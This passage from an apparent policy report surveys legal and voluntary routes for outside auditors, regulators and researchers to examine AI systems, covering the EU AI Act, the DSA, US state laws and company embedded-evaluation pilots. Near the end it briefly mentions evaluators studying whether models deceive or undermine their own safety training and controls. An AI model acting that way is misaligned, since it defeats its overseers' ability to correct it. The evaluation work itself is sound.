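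The European Commission's evaluation powers under Article 92 of the EU AI Act fit deployed AI systems imperfectly, because they apply to the model, and another business may have added the filters and instructions around it. The Commission also decides whether to carry out an evaluation. Article 92 sets no timetable and does not require the Commission to publish its findings.

Outside researchers and civil society organisations cannot apply for access. Businesses that build on a model can lodge a formal complaint against its provider, but a patients' group whose members received dangerous advice has no equivalent right under these provisions. It can send its evidence to the AI Office or members of the scientific panel, and it should say which of the Act's duties the provider may have broken.

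### Promises to evaluators in the Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, adds some access through voluntary commitments. Companies can sign it to show that they meet the Act's duties. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed, and Meta refused. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the promises to outside evaluators.

Signatories promise to have qualified independent evaluators test models with systemic risk as part of their risk assessment. A company can skip this step if its model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already gone through the process, or if it searched early for evaluators, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

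After launch, signatories also promise to give an "adequate" number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, its chain of thought, and the version with the fewest safeguards. They must publish their criteria for choosing among applicants, and they promise not to retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules.

This is the closest the EU's rules for AI models come to an application procedure for universities or non-profits. But the company writes the criteria, picks the evaluators and decides how many are adequate, and the Code gives rejected applicants no appeal. They should keep the correspondence and send it to the AI Office, which can consider broken promises when it judges whether a signatory complies with the Act.

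In *Addressing the Regulatory Gap* (2024), Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues compared the AI Act with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Vetted researchers can apply for a company's data under the Digital Services Act, but the AI Act gave researchers and civil society no such right. The paper argued that effective oversight needs audits by these groups as well as compliance checks. It called for amendments and further EU rules to give certain third parties access to data and models.

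The July 2026 regulation gave the Commission more extensive access but did not extend it to these groups. Security is a reason to restrict weights and unfiltered models to a small number of people. It is a much weaker reason to withhold usage statistics or higher query limits, which civil society groups need to answer many of their questions.

### Illinois: an audit of the company's promises

American laws have mostly required the company to hire and pay an auditor. Illinois was the first US state to require this of the developers of the most advanced models, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. It applies to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. From 1 January 2028, each must hire an independent auditor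 every year.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires these companies to publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The auditor checks whether they followed it, and so could complete the audit without prompting a model, or find that a company fully complied with a weak framework. The law defines catastrophic risk as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident. The audit doesn't cover bad medical advice to individual users unless the company's framework mentions it.

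The auditor has a right to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. The company may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may forbid notes and copies. It is unclear whether "materials" includes staff interviews or model tests, so drafters elsewhere should name both.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to two state offices. DLA Piper points out that no provision gives a state body an explicit right to the full version. But the engrossed bill exempts unredacted reports in the state's possession from freedom-of-information requests, so the drafters apparently expected the state to obtain some.

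Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. The penalty clause covers failure to have an audit performed, but it does not separately list refusal to show the auditor a document. To penalize a refusal, the attorney general would have to argue that an audit without the necessary documents isn't the audit the law requires.

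### NetChoice's objection

The technology trade association NetChoice argued in its *Testimony in Opposition to Illinois SB 315* (2026) that nobody could carry out the audits the bill required. The bill called for audits under "generally accepted auditing standards", but NetChoice said there were no such standards for the safety of advanced AI models and no way to certify auditors. It said companies would have to hire "non-existent auditors" or risk penalties of up to $3 million. NetChoice also objected to terms such as "meaningful human oversight", which an auditor could read in several ways. It asked legislators to drop the audit requirement, or at least to wait for an independent study of whether the necessary standards and evaluators could exist.

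MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* calculated that the 2028 start would still leave about a year and a half to build expertise. But NetChoice had already complained that the bill gave nobody the job of writing the standards, a problem that more time does not fix.

A better answer to the objection is that an auditor doesn't need an agreed science of AI safety to check whether a company ran the tests it promised and whether the right manager approved the release. Auditors do this kind of compliance work in other industries. The objection is stronger where a law requires auditors to judge whether the model is safe. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) acknowledges that it is still very hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know.

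Virginia's law SB 384 requires state officials to first evaluate whether a system of independent verification organisations would be feasible. Illinois could instead have named a body to issue audit standards before 2028, which would have resolved NetChoice's main complaint without removing the audit requirement.

### What happened in New York City

Since July 2023, New York City has enforced an audit law that left important terms open to interpretation. Local Law 144 covers software that scores or ranks candidates for a job or promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool.

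The audit's main calculation is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool passes 40% of men and 30% of women, the impact ratio for women is 30/40, or 0.75. US employment lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. Local Law 144 sets no pass mark, so an employer with a poor result can keep using the tool, though publishing the figure could lead to a discrimination claim.

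In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students check 391 employers for the audit reports and candidate notices that the law requires. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices from 13 (3.3%). These figures do not prove that the other employers broke the law, because employers decide for themselves whether their software is covered. The researchers use the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer uses no such software, has decided that its software isn't covered, or is ignoring the law.

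Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, or employers with worse results may have concluded that the law did not apply to them. The study cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* (2024), which examined the quality of the audits. Auditors had trouble getting data, and people in the field disagreed about who counted as a legitimate auditor. The researchers concluded that the law had not created an effective auditing regime and had left auditors, software vendors and employers to decide what it meant in practice. Sixteen interviews cannot show how common each problem was, but they help explain what the students found.

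Enforcement was weak as well. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of the city department responsible for it. The department had examined 32 companies and found one violation, but the Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 possible ones. The department had received only two complaints about hiring tools, and 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline did not reach the right place.

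Several drafting choices contributed to these failures. The law covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" human decisions. Under the city's narrower rules, a tool counts only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule a human conclusion. An employer that says its recruiters merely consider the score is therefore probably exempt, and it doesn't have to explain this to anyone. If employers had been required to register every tool, including those they consider exempt, the department would have had a list to check.

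The law also puts the duty on the employer, although a vendor often holds the data. It gives the auditor no right to obtain data from either. The rules let several employers share one audit, which can hide a problem at one of them. Suppose two employers each assess 100 men and 100 women with the same tool:

| | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 50 | 30 | 0.60 |
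| Employer B | 40 | 48 | 1.20 |
| Both together | 90 of 200 | 78 of 200 | 0.87 |

Employer B's ratio is above 1 because the table compares women with men, not with the more successful group. Employer A can publish the combined figure of 0.87, even though women who apply there do far worse than men.

The city relied on complaints from applicants, who rarely know which software rejected them. The fines are also small for a large employer, at $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, although each day of use counts as a separate violation.

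Illinois has avoided the worst of these mistakes. It uses revenue and computing power to define which companies are covered, and it requires large developers to file a statement with the state, which publishes a list of those that have filed. Outsiders will at least know which companies should have published an audit. But like New York, Illinois makes the company choose the auditor without saying who is qualified, beyond requiring competence and no financial ties.

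### California's companion chatbots

California's SB 1119, called Adam's Law, covers companion chatbots, which are systems that can serve a user's social needs, for example by acting as a friend. The governor approved the law on 10 September 2026, and GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces the text. Operators that let children use such a chatbot must assess the risks to children and take many precautions, such as having a plan for responding to talk of suicide.

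An auditor must check compliance by 1 January 2029 or before the chatbot's first public release, whichever is later. After that, audits are required every two years and before any major change that the operator's own assessment found would increase the risk to children. Operators with less than $500 million in annual revenue, including many of the small companies that sell AI companions, are exempt until 2032.

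The auditor has a right to "all documentation reasonably necessary". The report has to describe the tests the operator ran on its safeguards, but the law doesn't expressly entitle the auditor to run new tests or to read a sample of children's conversations. A safeguard that works in the operator's tests but fails in long, real conversations could therefore pass the audit.

The operator receives the full report. The attorney general gets a summary within 30 business days and can request the full report only "for cause". The operator may then redact trade secrets and private information, and the copy the attorney general receives is confidential. The public sees a high-level summary, and researchers have no right to see more.

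Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and up to $15,000 for an intentional one. A negligent violation affecting 10,000 children could therefore cost up to $50 million. It is less clear how many children would count as affected by a missed audit. Parents can sue over actual harm caused by the lack of certain safeguards, but not over a missed audit.

Outsiders could also face New York's problem of null compliance. When an operator has published no audit, they may not be able to tell whether it bans children, earns too little revenue to be covered, or is breaking the law. The law helps with the first case, since an operator that bans children must publish how it checks ages. A public list of exempt operators would help with the second.

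### Bills that are still pending

SB 1119 contains two versions of its audit section, and which one applies depends on whether another California bill, AB 1405, takes effect by 1 January 2027. If it does not, the version that applies sets rules on the auditor's independence and requires the lead auditor to sign under penalty of perjury. The other version omits these requirements, presumably because AB 1405 would regulate auditors itself.

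A third bill, SB 813, would have the state designate independent verification organisations with proven expertise. These organisations could check compliance with state law or assess a system against an "advanced safety standard", according to the California State Assembly's committee analysis. MLex's *California lawmakers proposing third-party assessments of AI systems* (2026) reports that the sponsors of AB 1405 and SB 813 announced in June that they were amending the bills to work together. Together, the bills could supply some of the standards and approved auditors that NetChoice found missing in Illinois.

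The most detailed federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, whose sponsors include Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. They introduced it as H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It has not become law, and if Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

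The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require annual compliance audits much like those in Illinois. Companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would also need continuous assessment by a federally licensed verification organisation. This organisation would judge both whether the company follows its own framework and whether its safeguards are adequate, and would report at least every six months.

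This right would be more usable than the one in Illinois for several reasons. Both kinds of assessor could demand access to "personnel" and "systems" as well as records. The licensed organisation would have to describe in its report any important limit on its access. It would send the report to the company and the government at the same time, so the company could not edit it first, and federal officials could request the unredacted version. The penalty clause expressly covers refusal of access, at up to $1 million a day. For a company with annual revenue of $5 billion, about 150 days of penalties at the maximum rate would equal the EU's 3% maximum.

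A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend use of the model. Supporters quoted by Capitol Releases argue that oversight by such organisations can adapt faster than fixed rules can. But the company would still choose and pay its verifier. The bill would also protect licensed verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they had assessed. This would attract more verifiers but give them less reason to be careful.

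Federal action could also displace state law. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the FRONTIER Act grew out of a draft, the Great American AI Act, that would have restricted state rules for three years. The new bill's sponsors also want uniform national standards instead of rules that vary by state.

Other proposals would have the government do the testing itself. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a bill that would forbid companies to release an advanced model unless they take part in tests by the Department of Energy. Violations would cost at least $1 million a day. In July 2026 Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill for a framework for testing before deployment, according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

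Government testing can be weak too if the deadline favours the company. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a proposed federal framework under which CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, would run mandatory tests but could not block a release. A company could go ahead if the tests were not finished in time, so an understaffed agency would have little effect. But the institute also points out that there are only about five leading developers, so government assessors might work faster and more independently than a private industry built from nothing.

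### Other countries

Other countries also give access mainly to officials. China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require providers to cooperate with government inspections. Providers must explain the source, size and type of their training data and how their algorithms work, and give technical help. If a provider refuses, authorities can order it to suspend its service. The measures give no access to independent researchers.

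South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, lets the science ministry demand materials and send officials to a company's premises when it suspects a violation. The maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), which would hardly deter a large developer. A Canadian bill would have let a minister order a company to undergo an audit, but it lapsed in January 2025.

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that US state bills and international rules repeatedly require developers to write a safety framework, disclose it and assess their risks. These requirements give outsiders more information, but a law needs a separate clause to give anyone the right to check whether that information is true.

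### The laws compared

| Law | Who may enter | Trigger | What the company must show | Who sees the result | Penalty for refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 91 and 92 | The Commission and experts it appoints | Need to check compliance, or suspected systemic risk | Documents, then the model, up to employee-level access or beyond | The Commission; no duty to publish | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
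| EU Code of Practice | Evaluators the company selects | Risk assessment, and access after launch | The model, including a version with few safeguards | The evaluator and the company | None of its own; may count against the company under the AI Act |
| Illinois SB 315 | Auditor the company hires | Every year from 2028 | "Materials" needed to check compliance | Company sees all; state and public see a redacted report | Up to $1 million, then $3 million, for having no audit; refusing documents not listed |
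| California SB 1119 | Auditor the company hires | By 2029 or first release, then every two years and before riskier changes | Documentation | Company sees all; attorney general gets a summary, or a redacted report for cause; public gets a summary | Up to $5,000 or $15,000 per affected child |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Auditor the employer hires | Yearly, if the employer considers its tool covered | No right of access for the auditor | Public sees a summary | $500, then up to $1,500, for using a tool without an audit |
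| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Hired auditor; licensed verifier for the largest companies | Yearly audit; verifier's report at least every six months | Records, staff and systems | Officials can see the verifier's full report; public sees a redacted one | Up to $1 million a day |

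## Applying for data as a vetted researcher in the European Union

Unlike the AI Act, the Digital Services Act lets vetted researchers apply for a company's data. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, a category for search services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI had declared 159.1 million users for ChatGPT's search function. According to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026), that is more than Microsoft's Bing and less than half as many as Google Search. The designation brings extra duties from January 2027, including a duty to give researchers data.

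The Commission has not designated Claude, so a researcher cannot use the Act to request Anthropic's records of Claude's German-language advice about drugs. The researcher could request such records from OpenAI, because risks to public health are among those the Act covers, but perhaps only for answers that used web search.

### How much of ChatGPT the law covers

The Digital Services Act defines a search engine as a service that lets people search "in principle, all websites" and returns results in any format. ChatGPT fits this definition when it searches the web and writes an answer from what it finds, but it also answers many questions without searching. *Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) cites an estimate that ChatGPT uses search for 46% of queries, which would leave more than half outside the search function that OpenAI counted.

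The Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" and did not settle whether researchers can request data on its chat function as well as its search service. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that the decision does not appear to separate ChatGPT's functions. They contrast this with Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network and not for its messaging service. They add that ordinary chats could be included if the chat function is one of the "related systems" whose risks OpenAI must assess along with those of its search service.

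Lorente and Gardhouse go further and argue that ChatGPT is a search engine even without web access, since people use it to meet the same need for information. This is a reasonable argument about the law's purpose, but it fits the wording poorly, because a model that answers from its weights isn't searching any websites. The "related systems" argument is stronger, but an applicant would still have to show how the chat function is connected to search, for example that the same model writes both kinds of answer. Until a regulator or court decides, a request about search answers is much safer than one about all conversations.

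### Two routes, and who can use them

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act contains two separate rights of access.

| | Article 40(12) | Article 40(4) |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Publicly accessible on the service, such as public posts | Non-public, such as usage logs and internal test results |
| Where to apply | The company | A Digital Services Coordinator, the national authority that enforces the Act |
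| Who decides | The company | The coordinator in the country where the company has its EU base |
| Civil society organisations | Any non-profit that meets the conditions | Only those that count as research organisations |

Under both routes, researchers must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, keep the data secure and show that they need it to study a systemic risk in the EU. Under Article 40(12), a consumer group or an election-monitoring charity can qualify without any link to a university. But this route gives researchers little data about a chatbot such as ChatGPT, because it normally shows an answer only to the person who asked.

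To request non-public data, each applicant must belong to a research organisation as defined in the EU's Copyright Directive. Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish media regulator that decides on requests for ChatGPT data, says in *Article 40 DSA* that this may include civil society organisations that conduct scientific research mainly to support their public-interest mission. An organisation with its own research staff and published studies could therefore qualify, but a patients' group that mostly campaigns probably wouldn't and would do better to join a university's application. Journalists and independent researchers can apply only if they are affiliated with a qualifying organisation. Applicants don't have to be based in the EU.

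### From application to delivery

An application for non-public data must propose research on a systemic risk, or on whether a company's measures against such a risk work. The Act lists illegal content, gender-based violence, and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public debate, public security, public health, children or people's well-being. A study of whether ChatGPT saves office workers time would not qualify.

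Each researcher must then prove eligibility. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), which sets out the procedure, requires proof of affiliation, a declaration of independence, details of the project's funding and a commitment to publish the results free of charge. An employment contract can serve as proof of affiliation. Disclosing a commercial interest is not enough, because the applicant must be independent of such interests. *Example DSA Model Application TikTok*, a fictional application written as a model for researchers, includes signed statements that no team member has worked for, advised or owned shares in the company or its competitors in the past three years.

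Applicants must specify the format and scope of the data they want and explain why they need it. This is hard because, as the Weizenbaum Institute's *Weizenbaum Policy Paper 14* points out, they don't know what the company collects. Companies have to publish catalogues of their data to help, but Katrin Weller, of the German social science institute GESIS, described the existing ones as underdeveloped and superficial in a talk summarised by Bruns (2026) in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*. Applicants can also ask for data that the catalogue leaves out.

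The delegated regulation's examples of data include records of what individual users saw, the results of product experiments, and logs of changes to moderation systems. The list doesn't mention chatbot conversations, but it is not exhaustive. Neither the Act nor the regulation defines "data", and companies tend to interpret it as ready-made, anonymised totals, according to a summary of Annabell's *Regulating a floating signifier* (2026). A team that needs individual questions and answers should ask for them explicitly.

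The application must also include a security plan that lists the risks of handling the data and the technical, legal and organisational measures against them. If the data is personal, the plan must give a legal basis for using it under EU data protection law. The team can propose how to receive the data, for example by file transfer or in a secure environment that nobody can copy from.

Researchers apply through an EU portal, either to the coordinator in their own country or to the one in the country where the company is based. For ChatGPT, the company's coordinator is Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán, because OpenAI's main EU establishment is in Dublin. Coimisiún na Meán encourages researchers elsewhere in the EU to apply to their own coordinator first. That coordinator then gives an opinion, but Coimisiún na Meán makes the decision.

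The regulator has 80 working days from submission to send the company a "reasoned request" for the data or tell the researchers why it won't. It can extend this deadline if it gives reasons and a new date, and the delegated regulation sets no maximum extension. In the reasoned request, the regulator specifies when access begins and ends and how the company must provide it. The regulator publishes an overview of the request on the portal, so later applicants can see what succeeded.

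The company then has 15 days to ask for an amendment, on the grounds that it does not have the data or that access would create significant weaknesses in the security of its service or the protection of confidential information, especially trade secrets. The regulator has another 15 days to decide. Commercial considerations alone don't justify an automatic refusal, though they can lead to stricter conditions of access. According to the law firm Matheson, a company that thinks the researchers are not entitled to any data may have to challenge the request through the Irish appeal system.

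If the company disagrees with the regulator's decision on its proposed amendment, it has five working days to propose mediation, which the regulator can decline. If the regulator accepts, the two sides have 20 working days to appoint a mediator and begin. The mediation can last up to 40 working days, and the company pays for it. If they reach no agreement, the regulator's decision stands. Researchers take part only if the regulator invites them, so the two sides could narrow the data request without them. Either side can go to court at any point.

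When the company delivers the data, it must also supply whatever the researchers need to understand it, such as codebooks and records of changes. It can't restrict standard analysis software or demand early deletion unless the reasoned request allows this. The approval covers only the named researchers and the stated project. A new team member, a second project or an extension requires a new application, and Coimisiún na Meán does not allow researchers to show the data to a journal's reviewers, so other scientists will find it hard to check the results.

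### An early request that failed

In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi describe one of the first applications. Their team of two computer scientists and a legal scholar, from two Dutch universities, wanted to study paid political content on TikTok around Romania's 2024 presidential election. They asked for public posts that were hard to collect and for non-public data such as reported content, shares outside the platform and internal moderation guidelines.

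The team applied through the Dutch authority on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened. The Irish regulator rejected the application on 19 February 2026, finding that it failed five of the seven criteria.

| Criterion | Why the application failed |
|---|---|
| Affiliation | The documents were not in a language the Irish regulator accepts |
| Independence | The team did not say enough about its independence from commercial interests |
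| Security and confidentiality | It did not sufficiently prove that it met the requirements |
| Necessity | It did not justify the data and time frames well enough |
| Publication | It did not explain clearly what it would publish while protecting personal data |

The two remaining criteria are disclosure of funding and a link to systemic risk. The regulator evidently accepted paid political content in an election as a suitable subject.

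The language problem was the easiest to avoid. Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* states that the regulator assesses only documents in English or Irish. This rule still applied when researchers submitted their application through a Dutch office. Goanta and Iamnitchi had also expected Dutch administrative law to apply, but learned that Irish law governed the procedure and that the Dutch assessment was only a non-binding opinion.

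The other failures had more to do with the standard of proof. The team had prepared its data plans as it would for a research grant, where academics mostly judge other academics, but a company's lawyers may challenge a regulator's decision in court. Goanta and Iamnitchi now advise researchers to involve their university's lawyers, data protection officer and security staff from the start. This is good advice, but it favours large universities, and a small non-profit may have none of these people.

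The team's timing was also unlucky. MLex's *Irish regulator clarifies application process for DSA researcher data access* (2026) reported the Irish regulator's guidance for applicants the day after the rejection. Later applicants know more about what the regulator expects.

### Results so far

Researchers had submitted 49 applications by 19 May 2026, the latest official count, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Most concerned social media, and some dealt with AI features. Brandstätter (2026) reported in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* that an official said at the time that no researcher had yet obtained access. Germany's coordinator had received eight applications by the end of 2025, and the applicants withdrew six.

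Weller said in a talk on 16 September that regulators had still not approved any request. On 4 September, Vermeulen and Lemoine had written that the German non-profit AlgorithmWatch was already using vetted access to study Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results. AlgorithmWatch has said that it requested figures on how many people still visit websites after a search, in the week the rules took effect. Its account does not show that it received any data, so Weller is more likely to be right. The request is still a useful precedent for ChatGPT because it comes from a civil society organisation and concerns AI-written answers in a search engine.

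More is known about public data, where companies decide on applications themselves. *Assessing the Operation of EU Social Media Data Access Mechanisms* (Bruns, 2026) gives results from the Weizenbaum Institute's tracker, which collects researchers' reports about their applications. As of March 2026, X had rejected about three quarters of the reported applications, and TikTok had approved about three quarters. The Commission found that X accepted 4.7% of requests. Both figures for X could be right if some applications received no decision, but researchers who report to the tracker may also differ from applicants as a whole.

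Approved researchers may still receive poor data. Researchers have repeatedly found the companies' data incomplete and unreliable when they compared it with data they had collected independently. In October 2025, the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok and Meta had failed to give researchers adequate access to public data.

The Commission has fined one company, X, over researcher access. The €120 million fine, imposed in December 2025, also covered other breaches, such as failures in X's archive of advertisements. AliExpress avoided a decision on researcher access by making binding commitments, according to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025). These cases concern public data. The Commission can also penalise a company that withholds non-public data from vetted researchers, but this power has little effect until regulators start sending companies requests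 for that data.

### Democracy Reporting International against X

Researchers can also go to court themselves. Democracy Reporting International, a non-profit in Berlin, asked X for public posts so it could look for coordinated manipulation around Hungary's 2026 election, and X refused. On 17 February 2026, Berlin's Higher Regional Court ordered X to provide its public data through an API, with no limit on volume, until 30 June. *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026) explains the ruling from the winning side, as its writers work for the non-profit and for the legal organisation that supported its case.

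The first dispute was over where researchers can sue. X has its EU base in Ireland, where litigation is expensive, and a lower court in Berlin had said it had no jurisdiction. The higher court treated X's refusal to provide data as a tort (a civil wrong), which allowed the non-profit to sue in Germany.

The court also held that Article 40(12) gives researchers a right they can enforce themselves, without waiting for the Commission. It rejected X's arguments that only individuals could be researchers and that the non-profit was an activist organisation with political aims. It also accepted the group's data protection measures and found that a period of about three months before and after the election was proportionate.

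Speed was decisive because German courts grant urgent orders only to applicants who act quickly, typically within one or two months. The non-profit had lost an earlier case about German elections because it waited too long to sue. The second time, it set X strict deadlines and went to court as soon as X refused.

The ruling was an urgent order, and it does not strictly bind other German courts, let alone courts in other countries. It also concerns public data, which the company itself had refused to provide. When the Irish regulator rejects an application for non-public data, the researchers' dispute is with the regulator and falls under Irish law, so they probably can't avoid the Irish courts in the same way.

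### A worked example: ChatGPT search and an election

Suppose a team at a French university wants to know how often ChatGPT search gives people in France wrong information about how to vote in the presidential election due in spring 2027, and which sources it uses. Harm to elections is one of the systemic risks under the Act, and the team can check answers about voting rules against official information.

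The application should first explain why other sources are not enough. The team's own test questions can't show what voters asked or how many received a wrong answer. A small pilot with those questions would strengthen the application if it found errors.

The team asks OpenAI for 4,000 answers in which ChatGPT used web search. Half come from the four weeks before the first round and half from the period between the two rounds. If about 5% of answers are wrong, 2,000 answers give a margin of error of about one percentage point for each period. OpenAI would select the answers at random from those whose questions match a list of French terms about voting, with no more than one per account. The list will miss some oddly worded questions, and the team should say so in the application.

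| Data field | Justification |
|---|---|
| The user's question, without names or contact details | An answer may be right for a voter in Lyon and wrong for one living abroad |
| The full answer | The team has to compare it with the official rules |
| Date, without the time | An answer about registration can become wrong once a deadline passes |
| Country, without a finer location | Limits the study to people in France |
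| ChatGPT's web queries and the pages it retrieved | Shows whether the search missed the right page or the model misread it |
| Links shown to the user, in order | Shows which sources the answer directed voters to |
| Model version and record of product changes | Shows whether errors increased or decreased after an update |
| Whether a notice or link to official information appeared | Tests one of the measures OpenAI might take against the risk |
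| Weekly totals of matching questions | Allows the team to estimate how many people received wrong answers |

The team leaves out account names, ages, earlier conversations and clicks because it can answer its research question without them, which makes the request easier to defend as proportionate. Users' questions could still reveal political opinions, which EU law gives special protection, so the team needs a data protection impact assessment. It should also say what it will publish, such as error rates and a few reworded examples, and that it will not publish any real user's question. The Dutch team's application failed partly on that point.

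Answers to the same questions without web search would make a valuable comparison, but access to them depends on the unsettled "related systems" argument. The team should request them in a separate application, which the Irish regulator allows, so that a dispute over them doesn't delay the main request.

The dates below are the latest the rules allow if the team files on 11 January 2027 and nobody asks for an extension or goes to court. The delivery date is an assumption, because the regulator sets it in each case.

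| Step | Latest date |
|---|---|
| Irish regulator sends OpenAI the reasoned request | Early May 2027 |
| OpenAI asks for an amendment | Late May |
| Regulator decides on the amendment | Early June |
| OpenAI asks for mediation | Mid-June |
| Mediation begins | Mid-July |
| Mediation ends | Early September |
| OpenAI delivers the data | October |

The data could arrive in June if there is no amendment or mediation. But the first applicants filed in October 2025, and according to Weller, no one had been approved more than ten months later. At that pace, the French team would still be waiting for a decision in late November 2027, so a grant that ends that year would be too short. A dispute with OpenAI would push delivery well into 2028.

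The reasoned request may also reach OpenAI only after the election. The delegated regulation doesn't require a company to preserve data while an application is pending, and a company can lawfully answer that the data no longer exists. Before filing, the team should therefore ask OpenAI's contact point for researchers how long the company keeps each field. The team should also put its own set of questions to ChatGPT every day of the campaign and save the answers, so it has data to analyse if the logs are gone.

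## Selecting assessors and protecting their independence

Under the Digital Services Act, a public authority decides which researchers see a company's non-public data. In most other cases, the AI company chooses who examines its systems, and it often decides what those people may examine and publish. An assessor is independent if it can report an unwelcome finding without losing its income, access or right to publish. This depends mainly on who appoints it, who pays it, who sets the questions, how long access lasts and who controls publication.

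In autumn 2026 the largest AI companies had to settle these points in public because they had promised to let in embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors working inside a company with nearly the same access as its staff.

### Evaluators inside the company

In a September essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluation. On 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee-like access". The idea is that evaluators working inside a company can learn things that a tester with an API can't. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), they can watch a model develop during training, follow the decisions about its release and talk to employees.

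Anthropic chose the consulting company Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Faculty will attack the models to find weaknesses, test their safeguards and assess whether they behave as intended. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such evaluations. Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report.

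On 22 September OpenAI set out its own terms for outside assessors, with four areas to test and seven principles for their work, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). The terms give the company time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

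Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work at OpenAI for four months. They will investigate whether models try to undermine their own safety training and controls, or those of their successors. Apollo insisted on the right to explain publicly what limits OpenAI placed on its work, which it calls "meta-transparency".

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a shorter project, lasting six weeks from early December. Transluce staff will review some of OpenAI's internal tests for problems such as deception. They can read raw chains of thought and use at least one unreleased model, but Transluce says this is not comparable to employee-level access.

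Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, was blunter in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She said that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo Research's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so the employee could not discuss a safety concern without management learning of the approach. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the pilots because nobody had forced OpenAI to run them, but judged that they did not fulfil Altman's pledge.

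### Who appoints the assessor

A company that appoints its own assessor can pick one it expects to be lenient and drop one that was strict. Employers do this legally under New York City's Local Law 144, and AI developers will be able to do it in Illinois. If a regulator appoints the assessor instead, the company loses that advantage, but the regulator may choose badly or for political reasons. As a compromise, the regulator could approve a list of assessors and assign one to each company. The company could object to a conflict of interest but not name a replacement.

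*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes standard contract terms to stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors. It also proposes an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit body with government-approved standards and the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. This body would be modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the auditors of US listed companies. Several of the paper's authors work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which would gain business from compulsory audits, but the proposals would also restrict those organisations.

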